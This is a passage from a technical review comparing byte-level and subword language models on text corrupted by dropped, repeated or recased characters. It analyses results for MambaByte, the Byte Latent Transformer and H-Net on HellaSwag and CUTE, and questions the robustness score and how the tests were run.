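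### Possible reasons for the difference

Dropping and repeating bytes at the same rate alter the same share of tokens, about 76% of four-byte tokens at a rate of 30%. But the two harmed Mamba by different amounts, so the number of altered tokens alone does not determine the harm.

The rates may not be equal, because the paper's description of repetition is ambiguous. It describes bytes as "repeated one to three times" with equal likelihood. If this means one to three extra copies, as in the ByT5 recipe, a 30% rate alters 30% of bytes and lengthens the text by 60%. If it means that a selected byte appears one to three times in total, a third of the selected bytes don't change, so the true rate is 20% and the text grows by 30%.

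Even on the milder reading, repetition at a nominal 30% alters four times as many bytes as dropping at 5%, yet it added only 1.5 times as many bits to Mamba's loss. The contrast between the two operations therefore probably doesn't come from the wording, though its size depends on how the wording is read. The wording also can't explain why repetition raised the two models' losses by almost the same amount, since both presumably read the same corrupted text.

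Dropping also destroys more information than repetition, but it does so for both models. At 30%, dropping increased MambaByte's loss by only 0.12 bits per word more than repetition did, while it increased Mamba's by 2 bits more. Most of Mamba's extra loss therefore seems to come from how dropping changes its tokens.

One possible explanation is that dropping letters creates misleading tokens. A missing letter can turn "slept" into "sept" or "night" into "nigh", and the tokenizer may have entries for these words. Repeating letters produces strings like "niiiight", which break into odd pieces that may have weaker associations. Khandelwal and colleagues found something similar in an LSTM, an older type of network that also carries a fixed-size summary forward. When the word to be predicted had already appeared nearby, replacing that earlier occurrence with a different word hurt the prediction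 more than deleting it.

Losing spaces could also matter, as it may have for Byte2Word, because dropping at 30% removes nearly a third of them. A test that dropped only letters could separate these two explanations, which the published results cannot do.

Another possibility is that the models predict that the noise will continue. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that errors in the preceding code made a model 7 to 200 times as likely to produce the same type of error. Similarly, after 100 damaged words, a model may assign too little probability to clean ones.

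With 30% noise, each byte has a 70% chance of surviving, so clean text remains a possible outcome. An ideal model of the noise that wrongly expected it throughout the clean chunk would therefore need at most 5.93 × log₂(1/0.7), or about 3, extra bits per word. Mamba's 2.87 bits under dropping are close to this limit. But if the rates are equal, the limit is the same for repetition, so this mistake can't fully explain the contrast.

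Antspeak has no such limit, because it alters everything. A model that predicted only more antspeak would give ordinary lowercase text almost no probability. Mamba's extra 10.7 bits per word add up to more than 1,000 bits per chunk. If the first ten words accounted for all of that, each would add over 100 bits, so Mamba's predictions probably stayed poor for much longer. Its perplexity was also far worse than a model would get by ignoring the context and predicting from word frequencies alone, so the context must have made its predictions worse.

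The tokenizer may have contributed. Wang and colleagues built its 32,000-entry vocabulary with a tool that, according to TensorFlow, encodes any piece outside the vocabulary as bytes. This keeps all the information, but a long run of isolated capitals is very different from anything in the training books and could leave Mamba's summary in a state that ordinary text never produces. MambaByte also receives unfamiliar sequences, but it always processes letters one at a time.

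Differences in the models' confidence could also explain some of the gap. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favour less confident predictors. Even if both models rank the same word first after reading noise, the one that is more cautious elsewhere may get the better score. Wang and colleagues' results don't show how often each model's first choice was right.

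### The missing baseline

Wang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to remove the corrupted chunks and give the models only the clean ones. This would show how much perplexity rises when the models lose the corrupted text altogether. A larger rise under noise would mean that the damaged text was worse than no text, and a smaller one would mean that the models still got useful information from it.

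Heavy dropping, heavy repetition, Antspeak and heavy swapping all raised MambaByte's perplexity by between 26.6 and 31.7 points. These are very different kinds of damage, so such similar increases may have a common cause. Perhaps MambaByte stopped using the damaged chunks, and its perplexity rises by about 30 points without them. If so, it would have scored much the same if the chunks had contained random letters. At 5%, dropping raised perplexity by 8.5 points and repetition by 6.2, which would mean that the model was still getting useful information from lightly damaged text.

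Earlier work suggests that removing the corrupted chunks entirely should raise perplexity less than this. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, found that extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. On PG19 itself, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, found that text more than 2,000 tokens back hardly mattered overall. Nearby text matters much more, and the first words of each clean chunk would lose it. Still, MambaByte's perplexity, averaged over whole chunks, rose by at least 80% under the heavy corruptions, which looks too large for missing context alone to explain. The earlier studies used different models and conditions, so they give only a rough baseline, but they suggest that heavy noise actively harmed MambaByte in addition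 to depriving it of context.

O'Connor and Andreas also show how to separate lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. They trained new models on altered contexts and compared them with one model given the full context and another given none of the extra text. Deleting everything except nouns from the earlier text removed only 20% of the usable information, meaning the improvement in prediction from having that text. Predictions worsened much more when they deleted words only at test time. Training Mamba and MambaByte on books with corrupted odd chunks would similarly show how much of their decline in prediction came from unfamiliar input.

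Removing the chunks would also create an unfamiliar input, since the text would jump to a new passage every 100 words, often mid-sentence. For their test-time experiments, O'Connor and Andreas trained a model with blank padding in place of some of the context, so that gaps would be familiar to it. As another control, Sun and colleagues replaced part of the context with clean text from a different book. In the MambaByte test, this control would show how much 100 irrelevant but correctly spelled words raise the perplexity of the text that follows.

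None of these controls would show directly whether a model understood a damaged passage. Testing that requires asking the model about the passage, or at least damaging the question, as *Dynamic Chunking* does when it measures a MambaByte model's accuracy on corrupted multiple-choice questions. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) scored five subword models by their answers, leaving the answer choices and the words containing the answer undamaged. Deleting or replacing words did the most harm, and shuffling the letters inside words did less.

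## The Byte Latent Transformer and Llama 3 on corrupted multiple-choice questions

*Byte Latent Transformer* (December 2024) applied the usual corruptions to three models with about 8 billion parameters each, over six times as many as ByT5-Large. It measured the models' accuracy without fine-tuning them on corrupted text.

### Choosing the likeliest ending

The questions come from *HellaSwag*, a benchmark by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019). Each question gives the start of a video caption or how-to passage and four possible endings. One ending is real, and a language model wrote the other three. Zellers and colleagues selected wrong endings that were hard for a second model to distinguish from real ones, then replaced any that people judged realistic. In one question, a woman chases a dog, trying to bathe it. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. People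 answer 95.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The model doesn't write an answer. The tester reads off the probability that the model assigns to each ending and counts the question as correct if the real ending scores highest. A common formula is

score = (1/L) Σ log p(next token or byte | the opening and the ending so far)

where L is the length of the ending in characters. Without the division by L, short endings would have an advantage, because every further token or byte lowers the total. Suppose one ending has 60 characters and a log probability of −60 bits, and another has 90 characters and −75 bits. The first wins on the total, but the second wins per character, with −0.83 against −1. *Byte Latent Transformer* describes its method as calculating the likelihood "over choice characters", which probably means a division of this kind.

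### Grouping bytes into patches

The Byte Latent Transformer takes in bytes but does most of its computation on patches, which are groups of bytes of varying length. A separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters first estimates how uncertain the next byte is, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(b) log p(b), summed over all possible bytes b

Entropy is zero if one byte is certain and highest if all are equally likely. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a new patch starts wherever entropy rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next, often at the start of a word. After a question about who composed *The Magic Flute*, for example, the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy after "M". The patches average 4.5 bytes on the training data, compared with 4.4 bytes for Llama 3 tokens.

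A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes the vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. Patches don't come from a fixed list, so the encoder can build a vector for "niht" from its letters. But the encoder still relies partly on familiar strings. It adds learned values to each byte for the strings of three to eight bytes that end there, and dropping a single letter changes many of those strings.

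Noise probably also increases the number of patches, because damaged text is harder to predict and so should contain more jumps in entropy. A tokenizer similarly cuts damaged words into more pieces, so both kinds of model probably use extra computation on damaged text.

### Damaged openings and damaged endings

The researchers applied the usual five corruptions, including dropping 10% of characters and repeating 20%. They tested each corruption three ways, on the opening alone, the endings alone, and both together, and reported the average accuracy.

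Corrupting only the opening resembles the MambaByte test, but when the endings are corrupted, the model has to pick the most likely of four damaged strings.

This also makes the scores depend partly on chance. If two endings have 100 characters each, one will typically lose three or four more characters than the other. For a model that predicted the noise perfectly, keeping a character would be nine times as likely as losing it, so three fewer losses would make an ending roughly 9³, or about 700, times as likely, whether or not it made sense. Dividing by length doesn't cancel this advantage, because dropping shortens the text. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the scoring method and not from poor comprehension. *Byte Latent Transformer* doesn't give separate results for openings and endings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

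The table shows accuracy in percent. The researchers trained the first and third models on the same amount of text and with equal computation. The first uses Llama 3's design and its 128,000-entry tokenizer. Llama 3.1 is Meta's released model.

| | Llama 3, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1, about 16 trillion tokens | Byte Latent Transformer, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
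| Dropping | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Repetition | 57.0 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Antspeak | 45.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Random case | 55.3 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Uppercase | 72.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| Average under noise, as printed | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Average under noise, recalculated | 56.9 | 64.3 | 65.1 |

The printed average for the byte model, 64.3, is lower than the average of its five scores. It equals Llama 3.1's average, so it may be a copying error. The paper's text also fits the higher average. It gives the byte model an average lead of 8 points over Llama 3, and the recalculated lead is 8.2 points, while the printed averages imply 7.4. It also describes the byte model as better than Llama 3.1, although their printed averages are equal. The conference version of July 2025 still has 64.3.

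### Byte input or more training data

With equal training data, the byte model did better than Llama 3 under every corruption. Its lead was 4.4 points for dropping and 9.6 for repetition. It also led by 1.5 points on clean text, so its extra robustness accounts for about 2.9 points of the lead for dropping and 8.1 for repetition. In the MambaByte test, by contrast, the difference was large for dropping and almost zero for repetition.

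All three models lost between 22 and 25 points under dropping. As in the ByT5 tests, much of this loss would probably occur in any model, and chance adds to it. Under repetition, the byte model lost 14.0 points and Llama 3 lost 22.1.

Training data can explain much of the byte model's advantage over Llama 3 in the same table. Llama 3.1 takes tokens as input, just as Llama 3 does, but was trained on about 16 times as much text. It made up 3.5 of the 4.4 points between Llama 3 and the byte model on dropping, and 9.7 of the 10.4 on random case. On Antspeak it gained 15.7 points and overtook the byte model, 61.3% to 57.9%. This may be because headings and advertisements on the web sometimes use spaced capitals, so a larger collection contains more examples of them. On repetition, Llama 3.1 made up less than half of the gap.

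*Byte Latent Transformer* concludes from its noise and spelling tests that more data can't easily provide awareness of bytes. The repetition result supports this, and so does the fact that training the same model on 16 times as much text takes about 16 times the computation. But on the other four corruptions, a subword model trained on enough text did about as well as the byte model or better. HellaSwag's validation and test sets have 10,000 questions each, so a score near 58% on either has a standard error of about half a point. The byte model's 0.9-point lead over Llama 3.1 on dropping is therefore weak evidence of a difference, but its 5.1-point lead on repetition is much too large to be sampling error.

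Llama 3.1 and the smaller-data model were trained on different text as well as different amounts of it, so Llama 3.1's gains may partly reflect the choice of text. The decisive experiment, still missing, would be to train a byte model on 16 trillion tokens' worth of text. That model should clearly beat Llama 3.1 if byte input and extra data help in different ways, but the advantage of bytes should shrink as the data grows if both have the same effect.

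Computation is another possible explanation. The researchers matched it during training, but for the tests they lowered the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1. This produced more patches and better results, but required more steps through the large transformer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Byte Language Models* that extra computation can matter as much as the type of input. Their byte model with 3 billion parameters scored 72.9% on clean HellaSwag, against 67.8% for a subword model of similar size, but it processed about four times as many positions. When they ran the layers of their subword models four times over, the subword models overtook the ordinary byte models on average across 21 question-answering tasks. They didn't repeat this comparison on corrupted questions.

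The raw scores also need adjusting for guessing. The byte model's fall from 80.6% to 58.2% removes 40% of its margin above chance. The robustness score in *Dynamic Chunking* measures this kind of loss.

### Reading damaged words and editing letters

A model that can read words with missing letters can't necessarily delete a letter when asked. *Byte Latent Transformer* tested the ability to manipulate letters with CUTE, a benchmark from Edman, Schmid and Fraser's *CUTE: Measuring LLMs' Understanding of Their Tokens* (2024). Its 14 tasks include spelling out a word, judging which of two words is spelled more like a given word, and inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters or whole words. In an example from *EXECUTE* (2025), a multilingual version of the benchmark, deleting every "e" in "there" should give "thr".

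The letter-editing tasks use 1,000 common English words, and each prompt includes four worked examples. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Task | Llama 3, 1 trillion tokens | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 1.1 | 99.9 |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 0.0 | 55.9 |
| Replace a letter | 0.4 | 48.7 |
| Delete a letter | 34.6 | 35.9 |
| Insert a letter | 7.5 | 7.6 |
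| Swap two letters | 2.6 | 11.5 |
| Delete a word | 75.5 | 56.1 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 27.5 | 54.1 |

The byte model spells almost perfectly but deletes and inserts letters hardly better than Llama 3. Llama 3.1 nearly matched the byte model on corrupted HellaSwag, but deleted letters correctly only 34.3% of the time. A model can miss several words in a HellaSwag question and still choose correctly, because it needs only enough of the meaning to rank four endings. CUTE requires the exact string, so one wrong letter makes the whole answer wrong.

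Some of Llama 3's scores are too low to be a fair measure of what it learned about letters. Guessing would give 50% on whether a word contains a letter, so Llama 3's 0.0% suggests that it didn't answer in the expected form. The 1.1% for spelling is also suspicious, because Edman and colleagues found that popular subword models, including Meta's own Llama 3, spelled words very well. Their scoring counts "H-E-L-L-O" as wrong if the expected answer is "h e l l o". *Byte Latent Transformer* acknowledges that different prompts might help the subword models. Leaving out these two tasks raises Llama 3's average to 32.0% and lowers the byte model's to 50.1%, which narrows the gap from 27 points to 18.

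### Byte models that learned to edit

Byte models can learn to delete letters accurately, so the low scores on deletion are not a limit of byte input. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained byte and subword models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters on about the same amount of text, then fine-tuned both kinds on a mixture that included CUTE-style tasks. The byte models deleted letters correctly at least 99.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% to 41.1% for the subword models. Across all the CUTE tasks in their test, the byte models averaged over 99% and the subword models 70% to 81%.

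The subword models had evidently learned the deletion task, because they scored between 95.2% and 99.0% when it used random strings instead of common words. Tokenizers cut random strings into short pieces, which exposes more of the letters. In a similar test by Edman and colleagues, random strings of consonants averaged 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for ordinary words, and models did as well or better on them in nearly every task. Because the comparisons kept each model and task the same, they are good evidence that long tokens make letters hard to edit.

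Grouping bytes can cause a similar problem. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, compared plain byte models with hierarchical ones, which do part of their computation on whole words. They fine-tuned each model either on CUTE tasks alone or on ordinary text containing 1% CUTE tasks. These are the CUTE scores of their 24-layer models:

| | CUTE tasks alone | 1% CUTE tasks |
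|---|---|---|
| Plain byte model | 97.5 | 55.8 |
| Hierarchical model most like the Byte Latent Transformer | 92.0 | 17.8 |
| Subword model | 46.4 | 33.1 |

The hierarchical model did nearly as well as the plain one after concentrated training on the tasks, but after diluted training it did worse than even the subword model, despite taking bytes as input. The Byte Latent Transformer has only a few layers that work on single bytes and had no special training on these tasks, so both its design and its training may have contributed to the 35.9% result for deletion.

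Edman and Fraser traced the difference mainly to attention. They started with a 12-layer model in which ten layers worked on words, and it scored 0.0% after training on CUTE alone. Letting attention in those ten layers compare single bytes raised the score to 64.0%. Letting only the feed-forward step, which processes each position separately, work on bytes raised it to 1.4%. The reliance on attention makes sense for deletion, since the model has to find every copy of the named letter. Comparing bytes this way also slows the plain byte model, which trained at about half the speed of the larger hierarchical model in the table.

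## H-Net and the share of accuracy a model keeps

H-Net, short for hierarchical network, learns to group bytes as part of its own training, whereas the Byte Latent Transformer relies on a separate model to decide where each patch starts. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* introduced H-Net in July 2025, along with a new way of scoring robustness.

### Learning where to cut

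H-Net has an encoder, a main network and a decoder. The encoder turns each byte into a vector that also reflects the bytes before it. A routing step multiplies neighbouring vectors by learned matrices, compares them, and calculates the probability that a new chunk starts at the later byte:

p = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. H-Net cuts wherever p is at least 0.5 and passes only the vectors at the cuts to the main network, a large transformer that holds most of the parameters. The decoder combines the main network's output with the encoder's vectors for individual bytes to predict the next byte.

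Learning where to cut is difficult because training works by small adjustments, and a cut is either there or not. H-Net solves this by blending each chunk's result with those of earlier chunks. If a cut has a probability of 0.6, the decoder receives 60% of the new chunk's result and 40% of the blend from earlier chunks. A small change in the probability then causes a small change in the prediction, so training can gradually strengthen useful cuts and weaken bad ones. A second term in the training objective pushes the model towards a target of six bytes per chunk. Without it, H-Net might cut at nearly every byte, which would save no computation, or so rarely that it lost information.

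The main network can itself be an H-Net, which gives a two-stage model that groups chunks into larger chunks. In the examples in *Dynamic Chunking*, the one-stage model cuts mostly at spaces, and when some spaces are missing, it often still cuts between the words. This could help under dropping, which deletes spaces along with letters, but a few examples aren't enough to establish how often it works.

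### Equal data and equal computation

The comparison is better controlled than those between ByT5 and mT5 or between the Byte Latent Transformer and Llama 3.1. The researchers trained all the models on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, in batches of about the same number of bytes, and adjusted the number of layers so that each model used about the same computation per byte. They added no noise to the training text. They then tested the models, without fine-tuning, on HellaSwag with the usual five corruptions.

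The models use equal computation but differ in size. A plain byte transformer runs all its layers at every byte, while the subword model runs them once per token, or every 4.6 bytes on average. At the smaller of the two scales, the subword model therefore has 760 million parameters and the plain byte model has 210 million. H-Net runs its largest part once per chunk, so it can have 680 to 870 million.

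The table gives results at this scale. Accuracy is in percent, and the noisy figure is the average over the five corruptions.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword transformer | 54.5 | 30.9 | 20.2 |
| Plain byte transformer | 40.5 | 30.7 | 36.9 |
| H-Net, a cut every six bytes | 54.7 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| H-Net, cuts at spaces | 55.9 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
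| H-Net, one stage of learned cuts | 55.5 | 36.4 | 37.2 |
| H-Net, two stages of learned cuts | 57.4 | 38.0 | 39.0 |

The last score may be a misprint, since the model's accuracies give 39.9.

Learned cuts do little for robustness in this table. The version that cuts at spaces is otherwise identical to the one-stage version, yet it scores a point higher. Even cutting every six bytes gives about the same score. The two-stage model does best on noisy text, but also on clean text.

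### What the score measures

The robustness score is the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives the noise:

robustness score = 100 × (noisy accuracy − 0.25) / (clean accuracy − 0.25)

A model whose accuracy falls to the guessing level of 25% scores 0, and one that loses no accuracy scores 100. The subword transformer's unrounded noisy average is 30.96%, so its score is 100 × 5.96 / 29.5 = 20.2. The plain byte transformer's score is 100 × 5.7 / 15.5, or about 37.

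The byte model's score is nearly twice as high, although it answered no more of the corrupted questions correctly. The whole difference comes from the score's denominator, which is smaller for the byte model because it was much less accurate on clean text. The byte model was slightly less accurate than the subword model on every corruption except random case, one of the five tested.

One way to interpret the robustness score is to assume that a model answers a share k of the questions correctly and picks one of the four options at random for the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. The score is k on noisy text divided by k on clean text. Under this assumption, noise lowers k from 39% to 8% for the subword model and from 21% to 8% for the plain byte model.

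A relative score is reasonable because raw accuracy on noisy text mixes robustness with general ability, so a stronger model can look more robust just because it started higher. Subtracting chance accuracy is also necessary. Otherwise, the subword transformer would seem to keep 57% of its accuracy, even though guessing would account for most of what it keeps.

But someone choosing a model to read messy text wants correct answers, and the subword and plain byte models give about the same number. Another reason the score can overstate a weak model's robustness is that the questions the model gets right are probably the easier ones, and some of these may stay easy after corruption. A stronger model also gets harder questions right, which may depend on details that noise destroys. Its score can then be lower even if it is just as accurate on every corrupted question.

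The plain byte transformer and the one-stage H-Net also have similar scores, 36.9 and 37.2, although H-Net is 15 points more accurate on clean text and nearly 6 points more accurate on noisy text. *Dynamic Chunking* reports the noisy accuracies beside the scores and the clean ones in a separate table. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) has since adopted the score and reports clean accuracy beside it.

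### Mostly a matter of capitals

At the larger scale, where the subword transformer has 1.3 billion parameters, the two-stage H-Net averages 40.9% on corrupted questions and the subword model 32.3%. Their robustness scores are 42.8 and 22.2. The table breaks these results down, and its last two columns give the robustness score for each corruption.

| | Subword accuracy | H-Net accuracy | Difference | Subword score | H-Net score |
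|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0 | 62.2 | +4.2 | | |
| Dropping | 30.7 | 34.7 | +4.0 | 17 | 26 |
| Repetition | 28.5 | 33.0 | +4.5 | 11 | 22 |
| Antspeak | 31.6 | 31.1 | −0.5 | 20 | 16 |
| Random case | 28.0 | 44.1 | +16.1 | 9 | 51 |
| Uppercase | 43.0 | 61.7 | +18.7 | 55 | 99 |

Uppercase and random case account for 34.8 of the 42.8 points (81%) in the difference column for the five corruptions. Dropping and repetition together add 8.5 points, and Antspeak subtracts half a point. Without the two case changes, H-Net's overall score would fall from 42.8 to 21.3 and the subword model's from 22.2 to 16.0, reducing H-Net's lead from 21 points to 5.

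The average therefore depends heavily on which corruptions are in the set. Of the five, the two that neither delete nor add anything test almost the same thing. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* found a similar pattern in its own comparison, where the subword model lost three times as much accuracy as the model that reads bytes when the prompt was put in capitals.

Capitals are also the easiest of these problems to fix without changing the model. Converting the input to lowercase turns uppercase and random-case text into the same lowercase text, but loses the few distinctions that depend on capitals. No comparable step can restore dropped letters. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 language models on sorting short requests by purpose, and found lowercasing much less damaging than random typing errors.

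H-Net was more robust to byte dropping only in relative terms, keeping 26% of its margin above chance while the subword model kept 17%. In absolute terms, both models lost about 27 points, and H-Net's lead of 4.0 points was no larger than its lead on clean text.

Comparing models with nearly equal clean accuracy avoids this dispute. At the smaller scale, the H-Net that cuts every six bytes scores 54.7% on clean text, and the subword transformer scores 54.5%. H-Net leads by 14.5 points on uppercase and 8.3 on random case, but only by 1.8 on repetition and 1.3 on dropping, and it trails by 0.6 on Antspeak. Byte input therefore seems to help a lot when only the case of letters changes, but only a little when letters are missing or repeated.

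### Where chance really lies

The score is calculated on the assumption that a model that can't read the text gets 25% of the answers right. This is doubtful on HellaSwag, because the endings alone often reveal the answer. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) removed the opening of every question and found that all the models tested still did much better than chance. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters fell from 62% to 47%. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same without the opening.

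If a tester corrupts only the opening, a model can ignore it and still do well. Llama 3.2 gets 47% right without any opening, which would count as a robustness score of 59. The score therefore means something different when the endings are corrupted too.

*Dynamic Chunking* refers to *Byte Latent Transformer* for its test procedure, which averages accuracy over damaged openings, damaged endings and both. The accuracies it reports look too low for such an average. In the study by Chizhov and colleagues, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 59% with the opening, close to the larger subword transformer's 58.0%, and 44% without it. If the subword transformer also scored 44% on the third of its tests with intact endings, its 28.0% under random case would require an average of 20% on the rest, which is worse than guessing. H-Net's test probably damaged the endings every time.

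The same difference in procedure may help explain why larger models score so much higher. Applied to the 8-billion-parameter models in *Byte Latent Transformer*, the formula gives 59 for Llama 3 and 72 for the byte model, compared with 22 for the subword transformer and 43 for H-Net. Size and additional training must explain some of the gap, but some may come from questions whose endings were intact.

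Damaging the endings also obscures clues that have little to do with understanding. Chizhov and colleagues had an AI model check all the questions, and it found grammatical errors or typos in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings but only 24.1% of the right endings. A model can often pick the right ending because that ending is better written. Random damage to every ending obscures this difference, so part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from losing this shortcut. Length is another clue. Llama 3.2 answered 72% of questions correctly when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

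This may be why Antspeak results are so alike. At both scales, every model in *Dynamic Chunking* scores between 29.8% and 31.6%, although their clean accuracies range from 40.5% to 62.2%. If the models could extract anything from the spaced capitals, the better ones should score higher. A simpler explanation is that none of them could use the text, and that length or some other clue gave them all about 31%. The true floor for Antspeak would then be about 31%, and the 5 or 6 points of margin that the robustness score counts for every model would not come from understanding the text.

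### When a model starts near chance

Sampling error is the other difficulty. If a model answers n questions with accuracy p, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

HellaSwag's public validation set has 10,042 questions, so an accuracy of 31% has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. If the test were repeated many times with new questions, about two thirds of the scores would fall within one standard error of the true accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every benchmark score, but *Dynamic Chunking* gives no margins of error.

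Dividing by the clean margin magnifies the error. An error of 0.46 points in noisy accuracy changes the robustness score by 1.6 points for the smaller subword transformer and by 3.0 for the plain byte model, whose clean margin is about half as large. Averaging over five corruptions reduces the error somewhat, but less than using five separate sets of questions would. The gap between 20.2 and 36.9 is far too large to be sampling error. The differences among the byte models in the first table could be sampling error, and another training run could also change them.

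*Going Deeper With Memories* compares five byte-level models that score only slightly above chance on clean text. One of them is DeepMem, which the paper introduces. DeepMem shortens a passage of 2,048 bytes to 16 positions for part of its computation while keeping an exact record of the bytes. All five models have about 100 million parameters and score between 28.6% and 30.3% on clean HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%. The corruption affects only the opening of each question.

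| Model | Clean | Dropping | Repetition | Average of five corruptions | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 28.81 | 27.97 | 27.50 | 27.51 | 66 |
| FastWeight | 29.95 | 29.18 | 28.54 | 28.65 | 74 |
| Small Byte Latent Transformer | 28.80 | 28.98 | 27.92 | 27.80 | 74 |
| AU-Net | 28.64 | 28.86 | 27.54 | 27.70 | 74 |
| DeepMem | 30.30 | 29.16 | 28.64 | 28.73 | 70 |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracies. The small Byte Latent Transformer and AU-Net were more accurate after dropping than before, which gives them robustness scores of 105 and 106 for dropping. Taken literally, these scores would mean that removing letters improved the models' accuracy.

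The rise for the Byte Latent Transformer is 0.18 points, or 18 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a paired comparison for two results on the same questions, because questions that come out the same way both times add no error to the difference. The error depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If dropping changed only 500 answers, with each direction equally likely, one direction would typically outnumber the other by about √500, or 22, so a surplus of 18 is not evidence of a real improvement.

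All five models would have higher robustness scores than the best H-Net, which has 42.8, although each answers fewer than 29% of the corrupted questions correctly on average. Their scores are high because they answered few questions correctly on clean text and because the corruption left the endings intact. AU-Net, the weakest of the five on clean text, would score slightly higher than the other four.

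*Going Deeper With Memories* ranks the models by average accuracy over the clean test and the five corruptions instead of using the score. DeepMem comes first with 29.00% and FastWeight second with 28.87%. Nearly half of that lead comes from the clean questions. On corrupted questions alone, DeepMem leads by 0.08 points, which is far too little to show that it is more robust. The comparison also has no subword model, so it provides no evidence on whether byte input helps.

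A tester can avoid most of these problems by leaving out models that can barely do the clean task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* focuses its discussion of noise on the 28 of 41 models with clean accuracy above 30%, because the changes for near-random models are "noisy, uninformative". HellaSwag would need a higher cutoff, since guessing alone gives 25%.

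### H-Net with a changing chunk size

H-Net keeps its target of six bytes per chunk throughout training. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the target at 5 bytes for the first 60% of training, then raises it steadily to 6.5. This is meant to let the model learn fine detail first and compress more once it knows the language better. Another rule raises the target by an extra 5% if the training loss falls below 0.05. This rule probably never took effect, because the finished models' loss was about ten times that threshold in the units normally used for training.

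The paper, published in May 2026, reports greater robustness, but the gains are small. The table gives HellaSwag accuracy for one-stage models and the robustness scores calculated from it.

| Model | Clean | Dropping | Repetition | Average of five corruptions | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword, 770 million | 38.3 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 11 |
| H-Net, 680 million, fixed target | 52.3 | 27.9 | 29.2 | 30.5 | 20 |
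| H-Net, 680 million, changing target | 52.4 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 30.7 | 21 |
| H-Net, 1.3 billion, fixed target | 55.0 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 30.8 | 19 |
| H-Net, 1.3 billion, changing target | 54.9 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 31.6 | 22 |

At 680 million parameters, the changing target raised accuracy by 0.1 points under dropping and lowered it by 0.2 under repetition. At 1.3 billion, it raised accuracy under all five corruptions, by 0.8 points on average. This is more promising, but Dang and colleagues report a single result for each model, and a second training run with the same settings might differ by as much. They also trained models with 350 million parameters and fixed targets of 7, 8 and 9 bytes, which averaged 28.8% to 28.9% under noise, against 29.0% with a changing target.

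The difference between the two papers is much larger. The 680-million-parameter H-Net with a fixed target has the same size, target and source of training text as the one-stage model in *Dynamic Chunking*, but its robustness score is 20 instead of 37. That is no better than the subword transformer's score in the earlier paper. On uppercase text, it gets 37.7%, compared with 54.1% for the original one-stage model. Uppercasing is not random, so chance differences in how the text was corrupted can't explain this gap.

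Weaker training may explain part of the difference, since the later model is also 3.2 points less accurate on clean text. But its uppercase accuracy is 16.4 points lower, which suggests that the tests differed too, perhaps in which parts of the question they altered. The later subword baseline is also weaker. With 770 million parameters, it reaches 38.3% on clean HellaSwag, while the 760-million-parameter baseline in *Dynamic Chunking* reached 54.5%. This makes H-Net's lead over subword models look larger than in the original comparison, both on clean text and under noise.

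## Subword models converted to read bytes

The byte-level models described so far were trained on bytes from the start, so most of them differ from the subword models they are compared with in size, computation or training text as well as in input. Converting a trained subword model to read bytes keeps more of these factors constant, because the converted model inherits the original's main layers and most of its knowledge. If byte input alone made a model robust, conversion should improve its reading of damaged text.

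*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, published in February 2026 and later revised, converted two subword models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, to read bytes and tested the originals and the conversions on the same corrupted questions.

### Two stages of conversion

The converted model has H-Net's layout of encoder, router and main network, but the main network consists of the original model's layers. Those layers were trained to take one learned vector per token as input, so the first stage trains the new parts to produce very similar vectors.

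1. The encoder learns to produce, at the last byte of each token, the vector that the original model stores for that token. After reading the bytes of "owl", it should output the original's vector for "owl".
2. The encoder and the main network train together to match the original's probabilities for the next token.
3. The router learns to cut where the original tokenizer cuts. It looks one byte ahead, because "dog" may be a whole word or the start of "doghouse".

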